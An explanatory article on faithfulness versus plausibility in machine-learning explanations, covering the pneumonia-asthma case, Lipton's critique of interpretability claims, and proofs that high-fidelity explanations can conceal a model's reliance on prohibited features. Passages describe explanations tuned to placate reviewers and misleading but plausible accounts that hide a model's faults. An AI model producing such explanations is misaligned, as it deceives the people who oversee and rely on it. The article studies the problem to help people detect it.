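# Faithful and Merely Reassuring Explanations of Machine Learning Models

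## What is an explanation of a machine learning model, and when is it faithful?

An explanation of a machine learning model is an account, meant for a person, of why the model produced a particular output. Doctors, judges and engineers use explanations to decide whether to rely on a model or to find out what is wrong with it. But an explanation can give a reason that sounds right and had nothing to do with the output. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and *plausible* to the extent that people find it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other.

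A model here is a mathematical function that takes an input, such as a patient's record or an image, and returns an output, such as a probability of death or a label. Developers choose a general form containing adjustable numbers, called *parameters*, rather than writing the function's rules by hand. A training procedure then adjusts the parameters until the outputs fit a large collection of examples.

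A person can understand a model by reading its parameters if there are few of them and each belongs to one input, as in a model that adds up a weight for a patient's age, a weight for blood pressure and so on. In a neural network, each input feeds many intermediate sums, which pass through nonlinear functions into further sums, so no single parameter gives the effect of age or blood pressure. Somebody could work through the whole calculation on paper, get the right output, and still not know which facts about the patient mattered. The parameters describe the model completely, but a person needs a far shorter account, and any shorter account has to leave something out and can therefore misdescribe the model.

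### The pneumonia models

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large multi-institution project in the mid-1990s that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit the high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients, which is cheaper and, for people at low risk, safer. Neural networks were the most accurate method, but the project chose logistic regression, a much simpler method that adds up weighted inputs. On one dataset, neural networks reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.)

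The reason was that another of the methods, which learned explicit if-then rules, produced "HasAsthma ⇒ LowerRisk" on one dataset, meaning that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die. Doctors would object to this rule, but the pattern in the data was real. Asthmatics who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. A hospital that used the rule to decide admissions would send asthmatics home, withholding the care that had lowered their death rate.

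Nobody saw the asthma rule inside the neural network. Caruana and colleagues write that the network had "certainly" learned it too, but Caruana (2017) writes "probably" in the lecture slides *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*. The developers knew several ways to correct for asthma, such as removing the feature, so that problem alone would not have ruled the network out. They worried about errors they could not see. For example, pregnant women might also have received unusually aggressive care, and the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. Logistic regression had also picked up the asthma pattern, but it could be corrected by changing the sign of one weight.

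Two decades later Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the datasets: 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died, each described by 46 features. They trained a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions, which has the form

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $E[y]$ is the predicted probability of death and $g$ converts it to log odds. The constant $\beta_0$ sets the baseline, each $f_j$ is a curve for a single feature, and each $f_{ij}$ covers a pair of features. The terms add up, so a person can look at them one at a time. A total of about −2.2 corresponds to a risk of 10%, close to the average. Being under 50 contributes about −0.25, which on its own lowers the risk to 8%. Being 86 contributes about +0.35 and raises it to 14%.

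This model was slightly more accurate than less readable models (AUC 0.857, against 0.846 for random forests), and its asthma term lowered the predicted risk, as in the 1990s. The terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, and Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause but had not confirmed it. An expert can delete such a term, or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk, but whether to do so depends on how the model will be used. The 2017 slides call the unrepaired model a good one for health insurers, presumably because insurers want to predict outcomes under the care patients actually get.

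### Forms of explanation

The additive model has *transparency*, meaning that a person can inspect and follow its workings directly. A neural network usually needs a *post-hoc explanation*, one produced afterwards by a separate method or by the model itself. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 sources on how to evaluate explanations, distinguishes five types.

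*Feature attribution* is the most studied kind of explanation. It gives every part of the input a score for its importance to the output. For a pneumonia patient, the scores might be shown as a list with age and cancer at the top. For an image, they are shown as a *saliency map*, a heatmap laid over the pixels. The scores can be found by deleting or masking parts of the input and measuring how much the output changes, or by computing the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each input. The same methods work on text. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives the example of a fact-checking model judging a claim about the Rodney King riots, where the highlighted words might be "Rodney", "California" and "USA".

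A *surrogate model* is a simple model that developers fit to imitate a complex one and show to people in its place. It learns from the complex model's outputs, so a decision tree standing in for the pneumonia network would train on the network's risk scores, without information about which patients died. The tree can imitate the network for all patients or only for those similar to a particular patient.

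Explanations by example compare a case with other cases, real or hypothetical. A network turns each patient into a list of internal numbers, and a program can retrieve the past patients whose lists are closest to the current patient's. The program can also search for a *counterfactual input*, the same patient with one or a few entries changed, to see what would alter the output. This search can produce explanations such as "Without the asthma, this patient would have counted as high risk." Concept explanations, which are less common, use properties larger than a single input, such as a visual pattern that appears in the network's intermediate layers.

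An explanation can also be text. A second program may write reasons for the model's output, or a language model may explain its own output, which is called a *self-explanation*. Readers often treat a language model's *reasoning trace*, the text it writes before its answer, as an explanation too. Text is the easiest form of explanation to read, but it need not be connected to the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that training a text generator on explanations written by people mainly makes its explanations plausible and does not guarantee that they are faithful.

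### Faithfulness, plausibility and fidelity

Many later papers take their definitions of faithfulness and plausibility from Jacovi and Goldberg. Faithfulness describes how an explanation relates to the model, and plausibility describes how it relates to the reader. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) states that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the model was right.

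*Fidelity* is narrower and easier to measure. It applies to explanations that can themselves make predictions, and it measures how often those predictions agree with the model's. A surrogate that makes the same prediction as the network for 95 out of 100 patients has a fidelity of 95%. The surrogate might still use different information, such as blood pressure where the network uses asthma. Whether that makes it unfaithful depends on whether a faithful explanation must match the model's inner workings or only its outputs.

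Writers use these terms inconsistently. Jacovi and Goldberg found faithfulness, or something close to it, under names including "accountability", "descriptive accuracy" and "robustness". In *Evaluating Explainability*, a framework for medical devices by staff of the US Food and Drug Administration, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) use "fidelity" to mean faithfulness, or agreement with the model's underlying mechanisms. By "plausibility" they mean overlap with a reference answer, such as the region a radiologist has marked. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) records both "fidelity" and "faithfulness" in use for how well an explanation captures the model's behaviour, with many different formulas for them. Readers therefore have to check whether a claim of "high fidelity" rests on a count of matching outputs or on some test of the mechanism. Part of the trouble is that nobody can observe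 a network's decision process directly. Sun notes that researchers measure faithfulness through proxies, which can disagree.

A faithful explanation also need not be true of the world. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) describes a hypothetical scientist whose model tracks a phenomenon perfectly and whose explanation faithfully reports how the model is organised. She still cannot conclude that the phenomenon is organised the same way, because both could hold even if it were not. Similarly, "Asthma lowered the score" is true of the additive model and reflects a real regularity in the hospital records, but it is false as a statement about what asthma does to somebody with pneumonia. Caruana and colleagues warn against causal readings of their models because the models rest on correlation, even though they explain their own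 predictions accurately.

### The four combinations

Crossing faithfulness with plausibility gives four cases. The remarks in the table are invented, and all of them concern the additive model of 2015.

| | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | "Cancer raised the score." The cancer term does raise it, as a doctor would expect. | "Asthma lowered the score." The asthma term does lower it, and a doctor would object. |
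| **Unfaithful** | "Stable vital signs lowered the score", about a patient whose score was low because of asthma. A doctor would accept it. | "A fever of 42°C lowered the score." The temperature term raises it steeply, and a doctor would object. |

The model and its danger to asthmatics are the same in all four cells, but the reader's chance of noticing the danger differs. A doctor who reads that asthma lowered the score sees at once that something is wrong, and somebody can repair the model. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, and cites stable vital signs instead, the doctor has no reason to look further and sends the patient home. Jacovi and Goldberg call that combination possibly "the worst-case scenario" for a judge who consults a prediction of reoffending and mistakes the attached explanation for the model's real reasoning. Lipton (2016) had already warned in *The Mythos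 of Model Interpretability* that methods tuned to satisfy people might produce "misleading but plausible explanations".

The remark about vital signs could mislead even if the heart-rate term had contributed something. The dataset gives a heart rate of 0 for 91% of the patients, meaning that nobody measured it or staff assumed it was normal, and no patient has a recorded rate between 40 and 120. A doctor would picture a steady pulse of 70, a value the model never received.

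A faithful and plausible explanation doesn't show that the model is sound. "Cancer raised the score" may accurately explain one patient's prediction, but the asthma term remains in the model and can affect predictions for other patients. The table also simplifies, because an explanation can be faithful in some respects and not in others. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for grading faithfulness instead of declaring it present or absent.

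### Rating explanations by how sensible they sound

Suppose a hospital asks a reviewer to rate the four remarks by how sensible they sound. The reviewer gives high marks to the remarks about cancer and vital signs and low marks to the ones about asthma and fever. The reviewer has then given a low mark to the only remark that would have led anyone to the fault, and a high mark to the one that hides it.

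Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, produced this effect on purpose. They used a sparse linear model that recognises handwritten digits, for which each pixel's contribution to each digit's score can be calculated exactly. They rated its explanations with the Pointing Game, a popular test that checks whether the pixel with the highest attribution falls inside a box drawn around the object. The explanations scored 100%. Then they changed the weights on one pixel in the top left corner so that it contributed more than any other pixel to every digit's score. All the scores rose by the same amount, so accuracy stayed at 79.51%. The Pointing Game score fell to 0%, although the explanations still gave each pixel's exact contribution.

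The explanation failed the test because the corner lies outside the box. It is a little odd to call a pixel the most important one when it raises every digit's score equally and so has no influence on which digit wins, but that did not cause the failure.

Tests of this kind are common. In the review by Dembinsky and colleagues, the evaluation method with the most references (119) compares explanations with a dataset of known answers. Some of those datasets are synthetic. According to the review, when people supplied the answers, the scores tend to reflect plausibility, so truthful explanations of an implausible model score badly.

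The framework by Lago and colleagues goes further by building the preference into its order of testing. An explanation method must first give stable results and then agree with expert annotations before anyone checks it against the model. A method that fails on plausibility, they write, may lack meaningful insight "regardless of its connection to the model's internal mechanisms". Applied to the pneumonia models, that order could throw out the asthma finding, although a method tested across many cases could pass overall despite one alarming result. The same paper also contains a good counterexample to its ordering, a flawed classifier that separates sick from healthy patients by patient information in the background of the image. A heatmap that highlights the background would score low on plausibility but describe that classifier correctly. Lago and colleagues conclude that evaluators should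 measure plausibility and faithfulness independently, which is hard to reconcile with requiring a method to pass one test before it gets the other.

An odd-looking explanation may just be wrong, like the remark about fever. Dembinsky and colleagues describe four possibilities for a heatmap. A convincing heatmap may come from a sound model and a sound explanation method, or from a flawed model and a method that misdescribes it. A strange one means that either the model or the method has failed, and people cannot tell which by looking. Judging by appearance gives the right verdict in one of these four cases. Jacovi and Goldberg would keep human judgement out of faithfulness tests altogether. They argue that people who could recognise a faithful explanation by reading it would already understand the model and would not need an explanation.

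The team in the 1990s did not have this problem because the rule they read was part of the model. If a post-hoc method applied to the neural network had produced the same statement about asthma, they would have had to check it, for instance by changing a patient's asthma entry from yes to no and running the network again.

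## What did Lipton say was wrong with claims of interpretability?

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, presented at a workshop in 2016 and published in revised form in two computing magazines in 2018, Zachary Lipton mainly criticized how researchers used the word "interpretable". Lipton observed that many papers described a model this way, but few defined the term or said why the property was useful. Lipton looked at how the papers used the word and concluded that it had no agreed meaning, which gave claims about it a "quasi-scientific character".

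Lipton then reviews the varied reasons people give for wanting interpretable models and the varied methods researchers offer them. A method that suits one purpose can be useless for another, so anyone who calls a model interpretable must name the purpose before others can test the claim.

### The goals behind the demand

Developers usually judge a model by its accuracy on examples held back from training, which they can calculate from just the model's outputs and the right answers. Lipton reasons that if people see a good score and still ask for an interpretation, they must want something the score leaves out. Often nobody knows how to put what they want into a formula. For example, a company that automates hiring wants productive employees, but it also wants its decisions to be ethical and legal, and it is hard to see how anyone would write a function that measures ethics.

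Lipton finds five such goals in the literature: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decisions. Trust needs the most clarification, so this section discusses the other four first.

Researchers interested in causality hope to learn something about the world from a model. A simple regression might show a strong association between smoking and lung cancer. But models are trained to find associations, and an unobserved third factor can produce one, so an interpretation can at best suggest a hypothesis for scientists to test.

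Transferability means that a model keeps working when conditions change, including when using the model changes them. Lipton's example is the pneumonia model, whose predictions would stop being right once a hospital acted on them and treated asthmatics less aggressively. Credit scores have a similar weakness. The American scoring company FICO trains its models with logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason, yet borrowers can game the models by requesting higher credit limits, which improves their debt ratio even if they spend just as much.

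A model is informative if it helps a person decide, and Lipton notes that it can do so without revealing anything about how it works. For example, a diagnostic program can help a doctor by retrieving similar past cases. Fairness is a more demanding goal. Courts use predictions of reoffending to decide whom to detain, and high accuracy gives little assurance that these predictions do not discriminate by race. Retrieving similar cases would do very little to show a defendant whether race had affected the prediction.

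### What "trust" might mean

Many papers offered interpretability as a way to earn trust, and Lipton asks what trust means here. If trusting a model means being confident that it will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model is already trustworthy, and interpretability serves no purpose. If it means feeling at ease, people may feel better about a model they understand, even when the understanding has no obvious use. Unlike confidence in a model's performance, this feeling can't turn out to be right or wrong, and anything that soothes people can produce it, including a false explanation.

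Lipton also considers two narrower senses of trust. One is confidence that the model will do well at the real task when that differs from the task it was trained on. A police department might trust a model to forecast crime accurately but not to allow for racial bias in the records, or for its own effect in sending more officers to neighbourhoods they already over-police.

Trust can also mean willingness to hand over control, which depends on where a model makes errors as well as how many it makes. Suppose a doctor and two models each misread 10 scans out of 100. The first model misreads the same 10 scans as the doctor, so a doctor reviewing its work would catch none of the errors. The second misreads 10 scans that the doctor reads correctly, so the doctor could catch them all. Although the models are equally accurate, only the first can work unsupervised without letting through errors the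 doctor could have caught.

Lipton points out the ambiguity without saying how to measure the difference. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jacovi, Miller, Ana Marasović and Yoav Goldberg supply a definition and a test. They call trust *warranted* if it is caused by the model's actual ability to do what users expect of it. Users who trust a model because its interface looks polished may never be disappointed, since well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models. But their trust is unwarranted because it would survive if somebody made the model worse. In the proposed test, researchers measure how much people trust a model, then damage or improve the model and measure trust again. The more the trust moves with the model's quality, the more of it is warranted. An explanation that only put people at ease would do badly on this test.

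### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

Lipton sorts the methods into those that make a model transparent and those that explain it afterwards. Transparency itself comes in three forms.

A model is *simulatable* if a person can take an input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but human capacity is so limited that people might disagree by only several orders of magnitude. Size matters more than the type of model. A decision tree with thousands of branches is not simulatable as a whole, although each prediction follows one short path through it. A compact neural network might be easier to simulate than a very long list of rules.

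*Decomposability* requires that each input, parameter and calculation have a meaning a person can understand. A branch in a decision tree might stand for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Lipton warns against accepting such meanings uncritically. In a model that predicts flu, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the other inputs include old age, infancy and weak immunity, presumably because people at high risk are more likely to get vaccinated.

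*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a unique solution, even for new datasets. Lipton wrote that deep learning offered no such guarantee.

The additive pneumonia model is clearly decomposable, since a doctor can look at each curve separately. But it probably isn't simulatable, because few people could keep 46 curves and a set of pairwise terms in mind at once. Just calling the model "interpretable" hides this difference.

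People have none of these three properties. Nobody can inspect a colleague's brain, so human explanations are post-hoc. Lipton writes that people may decide by one process and explain by another, and he treats this as a reason to take post-hoc explanation seriously. Post-hoc methods also let developers explain an opaque model without giving up any of its accuracy.

Lipton is more critical of particular methods. A saliency map describes the model's behaviour around one image only, and a change to a single pixel may produce a very different map. Another popular method fits a small linear surrogate to the model's behaviour near one input. When the input is an image, the method first divides it into patches, and the explanation may depend strongly on where the patches fall. Because nobody has defined what the explanation should achieve, there is no way to say which division is correct.

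### Qualifying the claim

One of Lipton's four closing takeaways is that linear models are not always more interpretable than neural networks, since the comparison depends on which of these senses of interpretability a person means.

Lipton also argues that transparency can conflict with the larger aims of AI. Developers might use a transparent model to win doctors over in the short run, and so give up a more accurate one that would save more patients. He asks developers to make sure that a demand for transparency isn't just institutional prejudice against new methods. The conflict does not always arise. The additive model was slightly more accurate than its less readable rivals, and *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) derives conditions under which a model can be both fully expressive and interpretable, concluding that the supposed trade-off is an artefact of design. Cynthia Rudin,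 a computer scientist, went further than Lipton and argued against using black-box models for high-stakes decisions at all, even with explanations.

The most practical lesson is that researchers must qualify their claims. Anyone who says that a model is interpretable should define the term. If they mean that the model is transparent, they can show this directly. If they mean that it can be explained post hoc, they should state an objective and give evidence that the explanation achieves it. "Our heatmaps make the network interpretable" does neither. "Radiologists who see our heatmaps catch more of the network's errors than radiologists who see only its diagnosis" states an objective, and an experiment could provide the evidence.

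Researchers have followed this advice unevenly, and the vocabulary is still unsettled. In interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 7 of 15 practitioners and academics said that "interpretability" and "explainability" were interchangeable, and the others distinguished them. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) proposes a formal definition but acknowledges that it is not universal. *The Standard Interpretable Model* lists Lipton among the foundational authors but says that none of them showed how to get from principles to methods and metrics.

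Evidence is also scarce, though it is hard to say how scarce. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 used terms in the title or abstract that suggested tests with people, and 128 of those contained a human study, or 0.7% of the total. The search must have missed many studies whose abstracts used other words. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7%, but they also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which 1 in 5 evaluated their methods with users. The same survey found that 1 in 3 offered only anecdotal evidence, which is closer to Lipton's complaint because not every objective requires a study with people.

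The human studies were not all good evidence either. According to Suh and colleagues, many amounted to asking participants whether they thought something was explainable, yes or no. Others compared the new explanation with an obviously worse one, such as one with grammatical errors. On a generous reading, such studies satisfy Lipton's rule because they have an objective and a result, but the result doesn't show whether the explanation describes the model.

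A younger field, *mechanistic interpretability*, tries to work out what the internal parts of a network do, and its critics make much the same demand. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects to questions such as "Is this the honesty feature?" because they leave unclear what the researcher is trying to establish. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, want claims that a test could prove wrong. They imagine a translation model trained on text in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A researcher finds a unit in the network that makes the Spanish translation masculine. The unit might respond to doctors, which would be a bias, or to men, which would just be grammar. Both explanations fit every sentence in the training text, so the researcher needs sentences about women doctors or men in other jobs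 to decide between them.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, checked whether ten papers in this field had a section stating the assumptions behind their causal claims. None did, although six discussed some assumptions in passing. Lin and Liu picked the papers by hand and do not offer the count as an estimate for the whole field. They also report no such section in a further 30 papers, but this adds little evidence because the two people who coded them saw only titles, abstracts and publication details.

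### Explanations that placate

Lipton also warns about post-hoc explanations, especially those "optimized to placate subjective demands", because whoever optimises them might produce misleading but plausible accounts, "deliberately or not".

This could easily happen by accident. Suppose a team shows doctors two versions of an explanation tool for the pneumonia network, keeps the version they prefer, makes some changes and asks again. Doctors object to "Asthma lowered the score", so they prefer a version that cites vital signs instead. After enough rounds, the tool gives reasons that doctors already believe. Nobody on the team has lied, and each round looked like an improvement, but the network still scores asthmatics as low-risk because the doctors' choices changed only the explanations. A dishonest company could get the same result faster. A lender who knew that a model relied on race could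 simply choose a tool that never mentions race.

Lipton's own example is a system proposed by Samantha Krening and colleagues, in which one model chooses actions and a second model, trained to imitate the explanations of human players, puts the first model's strategy into words. Jacovi and Goldberg later pointed out that this kind of training mainly produces plausibility. If the first model had found a trick that no human player uses, an accurate description of the trick would have scored badly. Lipton does not report any instance of the system giving a false explanation.

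People do this too, according to Lipton, who compares the danger to hiring and college admissions. An admissions office may say that it chose one applicant over another for "leadership" or "originality" when the real reason was race or gender. The comparison fits partly because almost everybody accepts "leadership" as a reason, and the word is vague enough to suit nearly any decision, so it gives a rejected applicant nothing to check.

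The comparison is weaker as evidence. Lipton writes that several journalists and social scientists have demonstrated such disguised discrimination, but cites only a 2014 newspaper column about Harvard and Asian American applicants. A lawsuit later made Harvard's admissions data public, and people who have studied the case still disagree. *Does Harvard Really Discriminate Against Asian American Students?*, an opinion piece from the University of Maryland, finds no evidence that Harvard rejected these applicants because it thought they had worse personalities. According to the piece, they were less likely to be recruited athletes or the children of alumni. Among applicants without these or similar advantages, Asian Americans got in at a slightly higher rate than white applicants.

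Lipton's argument may not depend on who is right about Harvard, but the dispute shows how hard it is to prove that a stated reason is not the real one, even with years of records. Models are easier to test in this way, a point Lipton does not discuss. Anyone with access to a model can change one fact about an applicant and run it again as often as they like, whereas an admissions officer cannot forget the applicant and decide again.

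### Changes between 2015 and 2018

In his first treatment of the subject, an essay for the website KDnuggets called *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015), Lipton already says that verbal explanations can mislead. The reason he gives there is that they are short, and he does not mention the danger of placating people. He imagines a model that predicts diabetes and a sentence that explains a prediction by sugar intake and body mass. The sentence might be a fair summary if the model has a handful of inputs, but if it has a million, each contributing a little, a sentence about the most prominent few leaves out nearly everything. Lipton adds that people often build complex models because no short rule works, so they should not expect a short summary to explain one.

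An honest author can run into this problem, and a longer explanation would reduce it. In 2016, Lipton added the danger that an explanation could be tuned for approval. Greater length doesn't reduce that danger, because such an explanation can be as long and detailed as its readers like.

The title of Lipton (2017), *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, quotes an invented practitioner who says that doctors will not accept a neural network's diagnosis without an explanation. Lipton replies that few researchers have asked doctors, whose demands supposedly drive the research, what exactly they won't accept or what they want instead, and that some wishes may be impossible to grant. If people want a lending program to understand what a loan is, no explanation method can help, because the model doesn't understand it. Lipton adds that the only evidence offered that a model is interpretable is sometimes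 an appealing picture.

A researcher can follow this advice without placating people, the danger in the earlier warning, by asking them which decisions an explanation has to support. A doctor's answer to that question gives the researcher an objective to test against, while asking which of two explanations is nicer reveals only the doctor's preference.

The admissions example made human explanation look like a bad habit that machines might copy, but the 2017 paper treats it more like a standard they fail to meet. Some critics had dismissed the whole field because, they said, people cannot explain their decisions either. Lipton answers that every speaker at the conference could explain why they had submitted a paper and how they expected this to lead to a trip to California. People may lie or give incomplete explanations, but they draw on a broad knowledge of how the world works, which a linear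 model lacks.

Lipton does not reject post-hoc explanation in any of these works. The 2018 version still says that an explanation can inform people without revealing the mechanism, and it suggests that neural networks have an advantage here because they learn representations rich enough to visualise or put into words. Lipton warns against embracing such explanations blindly, supporting this with examples and an argument about incentives, but ran no experiments and does not estimate how often explanations mislead.

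Lipton also provides no way to tell a faithful explanation from one that merely pleases. In the 2016 version of the paper, he raised this problem when discussing a proposed European right to explanation, and left open how an explanation could be "proven correct and not merely appeasing". The 2018 version omits that passage and makes a more general complaint. Lipton writes there that researchers who generate verbal explanations have "dodged the issue of correctness", sometimes by asking people which explanations they prefer, and that those who produce visualisations also lack a rigorous standard of correctness. Anyone proposing such a standard would first have to decide what in the model a correct explanation must match.

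## What must a faithful explanation match: the model's outputs or its inner workings?

A neural network has inputs, outputs and a great many intermediate numbers. Researchers who call an explanation faithful have to choose which of these it should match, because the network has no separate part called its "logic" or "reasoning" to compare with the explanation.

The weakest standard requires an explanation to match the model's outputs on the kinds of input the model normally receives. A stricter standard also requires a match when someone deliberately changes an input, for example by switching a patient's asthma entry from yes to no. The strictest standard requires the explanation to describe the steps the model uses to get from input to output. An explanation that describes different steps fails this standard, even if those steps would always give the same output.

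Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the model's outputs, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match those inside the network, layer by layer. They borrow three levels of analysis from the vision scientist David Marr: what a machine computes and why, which algorithm it uses, and how the hardware carries out the algorithm. Researchers know the hardware level of a neural network almost completely. "Model logic" could mean either of the other two levels, and an explanation can be exactly right about what a model computes but wrong about the algorithm.

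### Two features that are always equal

Agreement on ordinary data guarantees very little. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020, Theorem 3.1) proves that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still mislead.

In their proof, every input consists of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Users want the model to rely on $x_1$ and would object if it relied on $x_2$, which might stand for race. The value of $x_1$ comes from a normal distribution centred on zero, and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. The model $B$ and the explanation $E$ are

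$$B(x_1,x_2)=\mathbb{1}[x_2\ge 0],\qquad E(x_1,x_2)=\mathbb{1}[x_1\ge 0]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. So the model uses only the prohibited feature, and the explanation names only the permitted one. Fidelity is 1 minus the probability that the two disagree on the data:

$$1-P\big(\mathbb{1}[x_1\ge 0]\neq\mathbb{1}[x_2\ge 0]\big)=1-P\big(\mathbb{1}[x_1\ge 0]\neq\mathbb{1}[x_1\ge 0]\big)=1$$

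The middle step replaces $x_2$ with $x_1$, which is legitimate because the two never differ in the data. Fidelity is perfect, but the statement "the model decides by $x_1$" is false because $x_1$ appears nowhere in the model.

To see the difference, somebody has to make up inputs that the data do not contain.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Model | Explanation | Can occur in the data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
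| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| −1 | +1 | 1 | 0 | No |

If all four inputs count equally, agreement drops from 100% to 50%, which is what a coin would achieve.

If the two features can never differ, the explanation will predict the model's output in every case, and nobody can come to harm by relying on it. But usually we know only that the features have not differed so far, and they may differ at a new hospital or in a new group of applicants. Accurate predictions also don't address the concern of a person who objects to the use of race itself.

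Features in real data are rarely equal, but a second theorem shows that they need not be. It adds up three kinds of error:

$$L(E,B)+2\epsilon_R+\epsilon_A\le\epsilon_+$$

Here $L(E,B)$ is how often the best unrestricted explanation disagrees with the model, $\epsilon_R$ is how often the best substitute model without the prohibited features disagrees with the original, and $\epsilon_A$ is the extra error from keeping those features out of an explanation of the substitute. If the sum is no larger than $\epsilon_+$, the error that users will tolerate, then a misleading explanation exists that they would accept. If each of the three errors is 1%, the sum is 4%, so users who are satisfied with 95% fidelity could be misled.

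### Agreement on changed inputs

The made-up inputs in the table test for the stricter behavioural standard. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) adopts a version of this standard for language models, counting an explanation as faithful if seeing it helps observers better predict the model's answers to similar questions. The explanation in Theorem 3.1 fails because an observer who believed it would predict 1 for the input (+1, −1), but the model returns 0.

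Under this standard, the choice of which changes to test can determine which explanation looks more faithful. A model might add 0.8 to a risk score if the patient has cancer, kidney disease or both, and 0.2 if the patient is over 80. An 85-year-old with both diseases would score 1.0. One explanation of that score names cancer and another names age. If a tester keeps only the named fact and deletes the others, cancer alone gives 0.8 and age alone gives 0.2, so the cancer explanation looks more faithful. If the tester deletes only the named fact, the score without cancer is still 1.0, because kidney disease is enough, while the score without age falls to 0.8, so the age explanation looks more faithful.

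Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that these two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, and that each can also conflict with a third test, which compares attribution scores with the size of the change in output. They argue that this happens because an explanation that only names a feature makes no definite claim. "Cancer" might mean that cancer was enough for the high score, which is nearly true here, or that the score depended on it, which is false. We can judge the explanation's accuracy only after settling which of these it means.

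They conclude that researchers share one notion of faithfulness and disagree about how to specify it. However, their framework allows only tests that compare a model's outputs on different inputs, so it could hardly have revealed a disagreement about inner workings.

### Same outputs, different steps

Some disagreements of that kind are beyond the reach of any input-output test. Take two programs that add up the whole numbers from 1 to $n$. One goes through the numbers in turn, keeping a running total. The other multiplies $n$ by $n+1$ and halves the result. For $n=100$ both return 5,050, and they agree for every other $n$ too. "It added the numbers one at a time" is true of one program and false of the other, and nobody could find out which by looking at the answers. (The running time might give it away, but that is not part of the output.)

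*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pair of small, noisy networks. One has internal loops, and the other passes signals along a chain in one direction. At the delay after which they respond, each input gives exactly the same output probabilities in both networks, so setting the input and reading the output at that delay cannot tell them apart, however many trials are run. Recording a single internal unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

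Training also produces such differences without anyone designing them. In an experiment by He and colleagues, 30 networks learned to track whether a sequence of binary digits contained an odd or even number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, but the smallest group of units that reliably carried the running answer contained two units in ten networks, three units in nineteen and four units in one.

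Whether an explanation matches a model's inner workings matters to someone who wants to change the model, but not to someone who only wants to know what it will do. For example, a programmer might believe that a program adds numbers one at a time when it actually computes the sum with a formula. If she wants the program to skip the even numbers, she will look for a step that does not exist.

The internal standard has difficulties of its own, starting with what counts as the same steps. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, studied networks trained on addition that wraps around after 59, as hours wrap around after 12. The networks place the numbers on a circle. According to Zhong and colleagues, some networks then add the two angles, as on a clock, while others average the two points and work out which slice of the circle the average falls in. (An outsider could get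 a hint of this from the outputs, because the slice method gives scores for the right answer that depend on how far apart the two numbers are.)

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, replied that both methods carry out the same, more abstract algorithm, much as two programs can search a graph in the same order while storing their lists differently. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, then disputed the lower-level difference as well. They downloaded a "clock" network and a "pizza" network from the original study and found that the relevant layer arranged the inputs in nearly identical discs. They conclude that the clock method is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. Whichever account is right, the claim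 that these networks work in the same way is neither true nor false until someone specifies the level of detail at which to compare them.

Several explanations can also pass the same internal test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to report whether exactly one of two inputs is true. It was small enough for them to try every subset of neurons. They wrote down two incompatible algorithms for the task, and both matched the network perfectly when the researchers swapped internal values and checked whether the output changed as each algorithm predicted. The test therefore can't be used to identify the unique ideal explanation that, according to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, each network contains.

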